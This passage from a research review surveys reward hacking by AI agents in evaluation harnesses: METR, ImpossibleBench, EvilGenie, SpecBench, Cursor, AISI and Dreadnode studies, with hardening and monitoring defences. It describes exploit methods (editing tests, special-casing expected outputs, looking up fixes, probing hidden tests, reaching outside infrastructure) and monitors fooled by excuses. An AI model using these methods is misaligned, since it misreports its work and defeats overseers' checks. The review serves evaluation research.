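The last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose a model gets 90% of 10,000 test examples right. Luck alone typically moves this figure by about 0.3 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000)). If an agent tries 200 equally good variants and submits the one with the best test score, it can expect to gain about 0.8 points from luck, assuming each variant's luck is independent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because variants of one model make similar mistakes. Nobody would call this tampering, and a human researcher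 might do the same. A final test on fresh data would remove the gain. In software, a similar problem appears as a gap between an agent's results on tests it can see and its results on hidden tests, which SpecBench measures.

### Safety claims and open-ended research

A claim that a training method makes models safer is harder to test than any of these, because the model has to behave well in situations that nobody has listed as well as in the tests. In an example from Leike, somebody who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a chosen input triggers. Even a careful reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read the training code and find nothing wrong.

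Researchers can make part of the question checkable by using a substitute. Kirgis and colleagues describe a project in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than they are. The harness could score the agents on the strong model's performance because the researchers already knew the right answers to the test problems. The score doesn't settle whether the method also works when nobody knows the answers, which is what matters for safety.

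Kirgis and colleagues instead kept the question open-ended and used expert judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, one about controlling the personas of language models and the other about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra money for GPUs to write a paper on each. The original authors then graded the agent's papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

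The graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests and presented weak negative results as findings. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The graders had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsh. Two papers are also a very small sample.

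In one sense this supports Leike, since the authors could judge in days what takes months to do well. But they could do so because they had already spent months on the same questions. Grading like this takes experts several days per paper, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers and why nobody could train a model on such grades at scale.

AI reviewers would be much cheaper. The agents could send their drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It raised many of the same criticisms as the experts but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Its verdicts are encouraging, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting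 early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more marketable claims but gave them up when the experiments failed. So the study tests whether reviewers recognise poor work when nobody is trying to fool them, but not what would happen if a model had trained for thousands of rounds on the reviewers' verdicts.

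### Results that don't show how they came about

A scoring harness can't verify some tasks even though the instruction is clear. Suppose an agent has to overwrite a confidential file with random data and then delete it, so that nobody can recover the contents. If a careless agent only deletes the file, a test that looks for it from inside the container, the closed-off environment where the task runs, gets the same result as if the agent had overwritten it first. The original data may still be on the disk, but programs in a container normally can't read the raw disk.

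Moving the scoring to a separate container doesn't help either, because a copy of the workspace contains no trace of the deleted file. To tell the two cases apart, the harness would have to record what the agent did, for example by logging every write from outside the container. Even that might not be enough, because many storage systems write new data to a new place and leave the old data intact, so an agent could follow the instruction exactly without destroying anything.

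Software repair has a similar problem that matters much more in practice. The usual tests check the final code, so they can show that a repair works but not whether the agent found the fix itself or copied the published one.

### The case that checking is now the harder part

According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, training agents is now often limited more by how well their work can be checked than by their ability. Alibaba's Qwen language-model team goes further in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), arguing that checking a coding agent's solution used to be easier than producing one, but now producing a plausible solution is easy and checking it reliably is hard.

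One of their reasons is that every check only approximates what people want, since people can't list all their requirements in advance and often notice one only when a result violates it. The other is that training makes the approximation worse, because the model learns to exploit any difference between the check and what people want.

In their account, a good check has to be cheap enough for training, faithful to what people want and robust against gaming. Most checks meet two of these requirements. Software tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are cheap and more faithful, but a model that keeps improving can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers, like those of Kirgis and colleagues, are faithful and robust but too expensive for training.

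The team's most detailed evidence comes from software-repair tasks that they had already hardened. They had removed later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. They then used an automated reviewer to examine the records of a Qwen model's runs and compared how often different kinds of suspicious runs passed the tests.

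| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team conclude that hardening removed much of the benefit of tampering, but that looking for the answer still helped. The lower pass rates are weak evidence for the first conclusion, since an agent may tamper mostly when it is stuck on a hard task that it would have failed anyway. The result for ready-made solutions is stronger evidence for the second.

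They then added a monitor during training that examined the full record of each run, including the agent's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched a sample of runs for new shortcuts and added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench, with the totals added up from the other two rows.

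| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, nothing flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

An evaluator who looked only at the tests would prefer the model trained without the monitor, which scored almost eight points higher in total but solved far fewer tasks honestly. The tests were the same for both models, so the evaluator would also need to know how each result was produced to see the difference in honest solutions.

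A serious weakness of these numbers is that they come from the same monitor that shaped the training. A model that had learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as honest. Some of the 20-point gain in honest passes could therefore be undetected cheating, and the experiment included no independent check to show how much.

The team also ran experiments on tasks that ordinary tests can't cover. For web pages, AI judges scored screenshots and code against a checklist. The judges ranked eight models much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect) but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Such judges may be good enough for a leaderboard, but training rewards individual outputs. Models trained against them also learned to write ever longer code, which raised their scores. A judge that operated the page in a browser, clicking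 and filling in forms, did not reward the extra length.

For whole programs written from a description, the team used an AI agent as the evaluator and compared its choices with existing test suites. Better instructions raised how often it picked the best of up to four candidates from 58% to 67%. Early versions often judged the code without running it, and some fixed the program's bugs before grading it. The longest and most detailed instructions made the evaluator worse on most measures. The team also used the evaluator to filter training data. A model trained on 9,139 filtered examples scored 23.5 on a coding test, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random examples and 24.8 for all 19,050 examples, unfiltered.

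These experiments support the claim that a check that works on today's model can fail once a model trains against it. Christiano accepted something close to this in 2022, when he wrote that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible, and that he was most hopeful about reward functions that get smarter alongside the agent. None of the experiments compares the effort of checking with the effort of producing, so they don't establish that checking is now harder.

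The Qwen team similarly concludes that checks have to develop together with the agents they score. Their monitor does this, but it lags behind the agent, because the reviewer can add a shortcut to the list only after it appears in the agent's runs.

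## How have successive generations of models treated the harnesses that score them?

Like the Qwen team's monitor, a harness can fall behind whenever a developer releases a new model. Since mid-2025, evaluators have repeatedly measured how new models treat the harnesses that score them, with results ranging from under 1% to over 90%.

Part of that range comes from evaluators reporting different things. Some count attempts to cheat, others count only the attempts that earn the score, and a few describe how elaborate the exploits are.

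### o3 on tasks tested against cheating

METR's June 2025 figures cover two sets of tasks. RE-Bench consists of AI research tasks, such as speeding up a training script, and HCAST covers a wider range of software work. METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents while designing them, partly to make them robust to cheating. Even so, an early version of o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, it tried to cheat in every run.

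Many of these attempts failed, and METR probably missed others. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they occurred. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, an AI monitor flagged suspicious runs for people to read. METR also tried both methods on RE-Bench runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three cheating runs and the monitor found four, but only two runs were in both sets.

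METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The tasks were also harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different. In the terms used above, o3 was in the position of a source-aware attacker. METR's impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, so tasks that had seemed robust during design stopped being robust a model or two later.

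Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this. After o3 planned to return the stored reference answer on a GPU task, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" all 10 times. On some other tasks, though, it reliably thought its exploits were acceptable. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who used this kind of exploit.

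METR also tested whether instructions would reduce cheating on a task that asks an agent to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while keeping the resulting model nearly identical to a reference copy. An agent can cheat by skipping the training and copying the reference. METR ran o3 20 times with each instruction and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also reports the results. The review was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

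| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Solve the task only in the way its designer had in mind | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| Avoid reward hacking | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs per row and a true rate of 80%, the measured rate typically varies by about 9 percentage points through luck, so the table shows no clear effect of any instruction. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent study, reports a similar result. In it, o3 cheated in 10 out of 10 runs, and clearer instructions made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut this to 3 out of 10. The author chose that warning after noticing that o3 treated the task as a game with a scoreboard. When the author rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague,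 the cheating returned. Ten runs scored by one AI judge can't establish much about any single wording, though luck is unlikely to explain a fall from ten to three.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Cheating is hard to measure if reviewers have to decide case by case what counts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible, so any pass is a cheat. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and changes the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers to the same question. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed.

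GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Among the eight models tested, the more capable ones generally cheated more on SWE-bench, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which accounted for over 79% of their cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Besides editing tests, they recognised the test and returned the expected value, redefined what counts as equal, or counted calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time. Each method made up more than 14% of their cheating.

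Because of this difference, making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Opus 4.1, but other models could still cheat without editing the test files. Hiding the tests entirely reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Instructions had a much larger effect than in METR's experiment, at least on the contest problems. On the conflicting version of those problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose instruction and 1% with the strict one. The strict instruction cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, it only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent hand the task back to a person worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although it did much less for Opus 4.1. Some agents evidently cheated because they had no other accepted way to finish.

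In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents contest problems, nearly all of which can be solved honestly. They put the test files and testing program in the agent's folder, where it could read or edit them, and held back other tests that it didn't know about. On the 145 problems with sound tests, they confirmed cheating in 0.7% of runs for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, 2.1% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and 0.7% for Google's Gemini CLI. In the Gemini case, the submitted solution was correct anyway. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some valid answers, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22% in the same order (four, three and two problems).

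Claude Code also submitted partial solutions, such as programs that worked for small inputs and guessed for large ones, in 20.7% of its runs. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately because a partial solution may be an honest best effort. Including them would raise Claude Code's rate about tenfold.

In May 2026 Gabor and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to ten, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. They found no significant trend in the cheating rate over time, though among Anthropic's reasoning models it fell as the models improved. Gabor and colleagues caution that cheating may have moved to harder tasks than the ones they tested.

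### Long coding tasks and leaked fixes

By 2026 agents could write large programs on their own, and two studies from May and June reached opposite conclusions about what better models do.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent could see tests that each covered one feature, while hidden tests combined several features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test would ask for all three in one query. Their measure of reward hacking is

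gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. However, nearly all models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that the agent failed. That share should fall as agents become better programmers, whether or not they become more honest. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from features that worked alone but not together. For example, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information. Such failures show a weakness in test suites, but they are little evidence that agents are disposed to cheat.

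In one of the rare exploits, Codex was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

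The gap also grew with the size of the job. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Showing agents more combined tests cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the compiler.

Cursor, which sells coding tools and trains its own model, examined a different shortcut, looking up an existing fix. SWE-bench Pro asks agents to fix real bugs that somebody has already fixed, so the answer may be on the internet or in the project's saved history. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting without seeing which had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. The agent found the fix on the web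 in 57% of all runs and in the project history in 9%. CAISI's reviewers had found successful lookups of later code in only 0.1% of older logs from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, though the models and test conditions were different.

Jain then removed the project history and blocked nearly all internet access. The table shows how scores changed on SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Drop |
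|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | n/a | n/a | under 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

On another version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the drop at the highest setting grew across Anthropic's releases, from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. The drop did not grow between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which lost 3.8 and 3.4 points at their highest listed setting.

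If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, those runs contributed about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but sealing the harness lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could therefore fix roughly three quarters of those bugs without help, yet it looked up the answers anyway. This assumes that the auditor labelled the runs correctly and that sealing the harness didn't also hinder honest work, an effect Jain did not measure separately.

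Cursor has a commercial interest in how people rank coding models, but the results made its own model look worst. A more serious limitation is that Cursor used old copies of the test environments. The maintainers of SWE-bench had already started removing future project history from theirs, so a current copy would not have had some of the leaks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, its estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model more than 100 software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to about a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes how that measurement broke down with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

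METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same simple agent software. In some runs, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon under three assumptions.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
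|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because few of METR's tasks are long, and those few largely determine the result for a strong model. Excluding the cheating runs left several of the long tasks with no data. Counting those runs as failures underrates the model if it could have done some of the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

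OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Hacking tests

Cheating is hard to define in cybersecurity tests because the agent is supposed to break into things, so the evaluator has to set limits on what it may attack. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of all 1,518 runs from a July 2026 test in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 such tasks under three different instructions. With no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the evaluation system. Removing those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The auditors found cheating by all but one of the models.

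About 15% of all runs passed by cheating, compared with the 0.3% that CAISI found in its Cybench logs. Some of that difference must come from the models and some from how each evaluator restricted access, but the two effects can't be separated using these audits. The strongest instruction, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it increased cheating in four models.

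The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more controlled comparison in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its tasks require an agent to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, with rules on which parts it may attack. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and flagged actions that broke the rules. Nobody had told the models to cheat. AISI analysed 475 runs per model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

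| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no correlation between capability and attempted cheating, and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters more. With 475 runs, chance alone can shift each rate by about 1.5 percentage points, which could explain the differences among OpenAI's three models and between Anthropic's two. The gap between the two companies is less likely to be chance. But the five models are all recent and span a narrow range of ability, which limits what they can show about the effect of capability.

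These are attempts, and AISI's monitor may have missed some. AISI also has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheat has inflated them. Asking the models was less useful, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### The measurements side by side

The rates below are not comparable, because the studies count different things and their harnesses had different levels of protection. The rates do show how much of the evidence comes from harnesses that an agent could easily exploit.

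| Study | Design | Models | Result | Hardened beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2025 | AI research and software tasks | o3 | Attempts in about 30% of RE-Bench runs and 0.7% of HCAST runs | Tested against cheating, but RE-Bench's scoring code was readable |
| Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025 | Tests contradict the description | Eight, including GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 succeeded on 76% and 54% of SWE-bench tasks | No, left open on purpose |
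| Gabor and colleagues, November 2025, revised May 2026 | Contest problems with test files in reach | Three coding agents, then ten models | Cheating by the coding agents on 0.7% to 2.1% of sound problems | No, left open on purpose |
| Zhao and colleagues, May 2026 | Visible tests for single features, hidden tests for combinations | GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.6 and open models | Smaller gap for more capable models, few deliberate exploits | Partly, by hiding tests |
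| Jain, June 2026 | Real bugs with published fixes | Claude, GPT and Composer models | 63% of Opus 4.8's successes retrieved the fix | No, then sealed for the comparison |
| METR, June 2026 | Software tasks up to about a day long | GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest detected rate of any public model on the same agent software | Partly, by hiding tests, with review of runs |
| Kouremetis, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 22 | 37.1% of passes involved cheating | No, published solutions were within reach |
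| AISI, 2026 | Hacking tasks with explicit limits | Five | Attempts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs | Secured infrastructure, with review of runs |

### Why the studies disagree about capability

GPT-5 cheated on 0.7% of the sound contest problems that Gabor and colleagues gave it. They also cite METR's finding that it cheated in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. On problems with contradictory tests, its cheating rate ranged from 1% to 92%, depending on the instructions. Because one model's rate can vary this much, a trend across models is meaningful only if the test stays the same, and even then it may reflect a feature of that test.

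An important feature is whether the agent can succeed honestly. Suppose a model cheats only when it is stuck. If it can solve a share s of the tasks and cheats on a share c of the others, then

cheating rate = (1 − s) × c

A model that solves 40% of tasks and cheats on 10% of the rest cheats on 6% of all tasks. If its successor solves 80% and cheats on 20% of the rest, the overall rate falls to 4%, even though the successor cheats twice as often on tasks it can't solve. On impossible tasks, which no model can solve honestly, the rate depends only on how often a model tries to cheat and how often those attempts work. This difference could explain why Gabor and colleagues found no rise in cheating on solvable problems, while Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that stronger models generally cheated more on impossible ones.

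Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes ImpossibleBench as measuring the capability to fabricate a solution, and his own benchmark as measuring the propensity to take shortcuts when honest solutions are available. His description of ImpossibleBench seems too narrow. Agents on impossible tasks are instructed to stop and report the flaw, so whether they cheat depends on disposition as well as skill. A stricter instruction cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% without reducing its skill.

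Models probably don't cheat only when they are stuck. Opus 4.8 looked up fixes for many bugs that it could apparently have fixed alone. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, possibly because an agent has to understand a task before it can fake a solution. If so, stronger models would be better able to cheat.

Whether newer Claude models cheat less also seems to depend on the kind of shortcut. Cheating fell across versions in both contest-style and SWE-bench tasks where agents could tamper with the tests, but reliance on known fixes rose between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. One possible reason is that Anthropic trained its models not to tamper with tests but did not discourage looking things up online, which resembles ordinary programming. The studies cover different versions, and none tested this explanation.

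Training also affects how often models exploit their harnesses, independently of general ability. Zhao and colleagues cite Thaman's finding that exploit rates were 0.6% without a late stage of reinforcement learning and 13.9% with it. Developers use more of this training in their stronger models, so cheating that seems to rise with capability may instead rise with the amount of this training. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much their models cheat.

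More capable models may be harder to catch. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on its SWE-bench tasks. Some agents justified their cheating as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this explanation. METR warns that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in a future model could mean that the model has learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating is therefore weaker evidence of a real change than a rise, unless the evaluator has tested the monitor on the new model.

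Rogero concludes that the results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. AISI's comparison, which found no trend, is probably the fairest because it counts attempts by several models on the same tasks with the same monitor. SpecBench is weak evidence here because its measure falls as programming skill improves.

### More elaborate exploits

Rogero is more confident that exploits have become more sophisticated, and the examples partly support this. In 2025 o3 typically altered scoring code it could read, although some of its exploits were already intricate. In 2026 Sol used its submissions to learn about tests it couldn't read. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answer key online and decoded it. Rogero counts two successes and sixteen failed attempts at this in Anthropic's tests. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems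 of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

AISI had a similar case on a smaller scale. It had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The agent wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

Nobody has measured the sophistication of cheating the way AISI measured attempts, so the evidence is a set of striking cases that evaluators chose to report. The tasks have also changed, and an agent with internet access and several days' worth of work has more opportunities to cheat than one with a single scoring file. If a harness leaves an easy exploit open, its designers may never see what else the agent could do. Rogero's review cites a METR report in which Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of runs on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often in elaborate ways, but the model gained less than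 a point from the leaks on SWE-bench Pro.

Even if more capable models don't try to cheat more often, they can produce more false scores because more of their attempts succeed. AISI likewise points out that better attacks on surrounding systems can do more harm.

### What the harnesses were protected against

These studies are better evidence about models' attempts to cheat than about how well hardening works. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini left their harnesses open because they wanted to observe cheating, as did Gabor and colleagues. In 2025, METR's tasks came closest to testing whether harnesses can keep pace with models, and the RE-Bench harness failed to. But METR had left the scoring function where o3 could read it, so the failure doesn't show what would have happened with isolated scoring.

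In Jain's comparison, the leaks in SWE-bench Pro barely raised Opus 4.6's score, so someone who tested the harness with that model might have concluded that it was sound. With the harness unchanged, the same leaks added 14 points to the score of the model two versions later, which made more use of them. A model that rarely exploits a harness may therefore just not have looked for its leaks.

Researchers have continued to fix flaws in that benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a corrected version by researchers at East China Normal University, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fudan University. They identified four ways agents had gained undeserved points, and one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points when they fixed them. This correction also came after the scores were in circulation.

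AISI's infrastructure is a single example of a defence that was ready in time. The agent's attempt to reach it from outside set off a security alert, and AISI says that no information leaked and nothing was damaged. It says the attempt could have succeeded if it hadn't built the infrastructure securely, and it has since strengthened its systems.

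## How well do hardened harnesses hold, against current agents and stronger ones?

AISI had its defences in place before an agent tested them, but one failed break-in can't show how often hardening works. Researchers measure that by running agents on the same tasks before and after hardening the harness.

### Fixed repairs

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* makes this comparison for 13 models, the newest of them Claude Opus 4.5. The models cleaned data, searched logs, rebuilt damaged datasets and sped up programs, without being told to cheat. In the original version, scoring scripts and leftover files are next to the task files, as in many public benchmarks. The hardened version adds four defences, which Thaman also tested one at a time.

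| Version of the harness | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Agent sees only the files the task needs | 4.1% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Strict scoring outside the agent's sandbox | 3.8% |
| Checks that the agent carried out each step | 4.4% |
| All four defences | 0.8% |

The defences barely affected the agents' ability to solve tasks honestly. The agents solved 83.2% of tasks in the original version and 82.8% in the hardened one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It noticed a leftover file that already listed them and copied the list. When that file was removed, it searched the log and solved the task honestly.

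If each defence removed its share of exploits independently, 1.3% of runs would still contain an exploit (6.5% × 0.63 × 0.80 × 0.58 × 0.68). The measured rate was slightly lower, at 0.8%, so the defences seem to cover different exploits.

The 0.8% includes only exploits that Thaman's detection rules recognise, so an agent that found a new kind of exploit in the hardened version would be counted as honest. He read 50 runs that the rules had passed and found no missed exploits, but a sample of 50 can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 6%, which is several times the exploit rate he reports for the hardened version.

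Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with the same exploits available. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and every model cheated more. The cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. He gives only one cheating rate with hardening, for all tasks together, so it is unclear how well the defences hold on the harder ones. He expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluations develop along with the models.

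Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested agents on a typical research job, training a small model to score well on a test. The tasks were to predict credit risk, classify images and judge whether a sentence is positive. The agents could edit every file in the project, including the program that calculates the test score, and they edited that program in half of their runs. Atinafu and Cohen then locked the evaluator by calculating the score with an untouched copy outside the agent's workspace, and after that no edit affected a score.

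Locking raised the median running time by 25% to 31%, mostly because active agents triggered more scoring runs, each with extra checks. For a control agent that changed nothing, the full set of protections added about 2%.

Tests with an attacker scripted to tamper with the scoring program and to train on the test data showed that the two exploits need separate defences. Locking the scoring program stopped all the tampering but none of the training on test data, while blocking access to the test data did the reverse. With both defences in place, all 120 scripted attacks per model failed.

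The models in this study were TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are far weaker than any current research agent. Both had a tampering rate of one half, and each ran equally often in two agent set-ups, so one set-up may have edited the scoring program every time and the other never. The study counted any edit to that program as tampering, whatever the reason. The locking result doesn't depend on these details. A stronger agent can't reach a file outside the workspace either, unless it can break out of the sandbox, a possibility that Atinafu and Cohen leave aside.

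### Attacking one's own harness

Fixed repairs stop the exploits their designers have thought of. For instance, the *Multi-step SWE* harness rebuilds the agent's program from its source code, so a prebuilt program left in the workspace has no effect. It also gives a score of zero if fewer tests run than expected. To find other exploits, its designers attacked their own scoring programs during development. For each successful attack, they added a check and tested it against the attack and the reference solutions.

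This takes a lot of work if every task has its own tests. Zhong and colleagues automated it with three AI agents: an attacker, a fixer and an honest solver. One weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, can fill all three roles. The agents follow this procedure for each task.

1. The solver tries to do the original task honestly. If it fails four times, the researchers drop the task.
2. The attacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has three tries and can read a summary of its failed ones.
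3. If an attack works, the fixer reads a record of it and edits the harness to block it. The fixer may not change the instruction.
4. The solver attempts the task again. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the researchers' program discards the repair, and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.
5. The attacker starts on the repaired harness. The loop ends after ten rounds of attack, or earlier if all three tries fail.

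Repetition matters because the attacker has no reason to look for the harder holes while an easy one is open.

To make up for its weakness, the attacker is allowed to read the scoring code, even though the agents scored later normally can't. A weak model can then look up how a harness measures time, which a stronger one might guess. If the fixer closes the hole itself, how the first attacker found it makes no difference to later ones. Zhong and colleagues told their attacker to ignore exploits that nobody could find without the code, such as overwriting an internal variable by name.

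They ran the weak-to-strong test described earlier on the repaired harness, attacking it with stronger models that could not see the code.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar loop in which BenchJack attacked benchmarks and a simple coding agent fixed them. When a benchmark's original design was good, three rounds brought the rate of successful attacks close to zero. The loop also stopped when the remaining flaws required redesigning the benchmark. BenchJack both guided the repairs and measured their success, so the low rates reflect what BenchJack could still find and are weaker evidence about other attackers.

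### June 2026: success on KernelBench, less on Terminal Bench

On KernelBench, the hardened harness stopped every attack that Zhong and colleagues tested. They collected 49 blind attacks from each of two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Before hardening, 76% of Gemini's attacks and 61% of Claude's succeeded, and afterwards none did. They also had Gemini try 15 publicly reported exploits in 133 hinted attacks, and the success rate fell from 62% to 0% after hardening.

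A result of 0 out of 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times, so a kernel that faked a threefold speedup would not be counted. The attackers were trying for the highest possible speedup, which makes modest fakes less likely here than in ordinary use.

All of these attacks targeted one task, multiplying two square matrices. They are a fair test of the scoring code, which all the basic KernelBench tasks share. But they are much weaker evidence about tasks with a mathematical shortcut, such as the one where the right answer is the same constant for every input.

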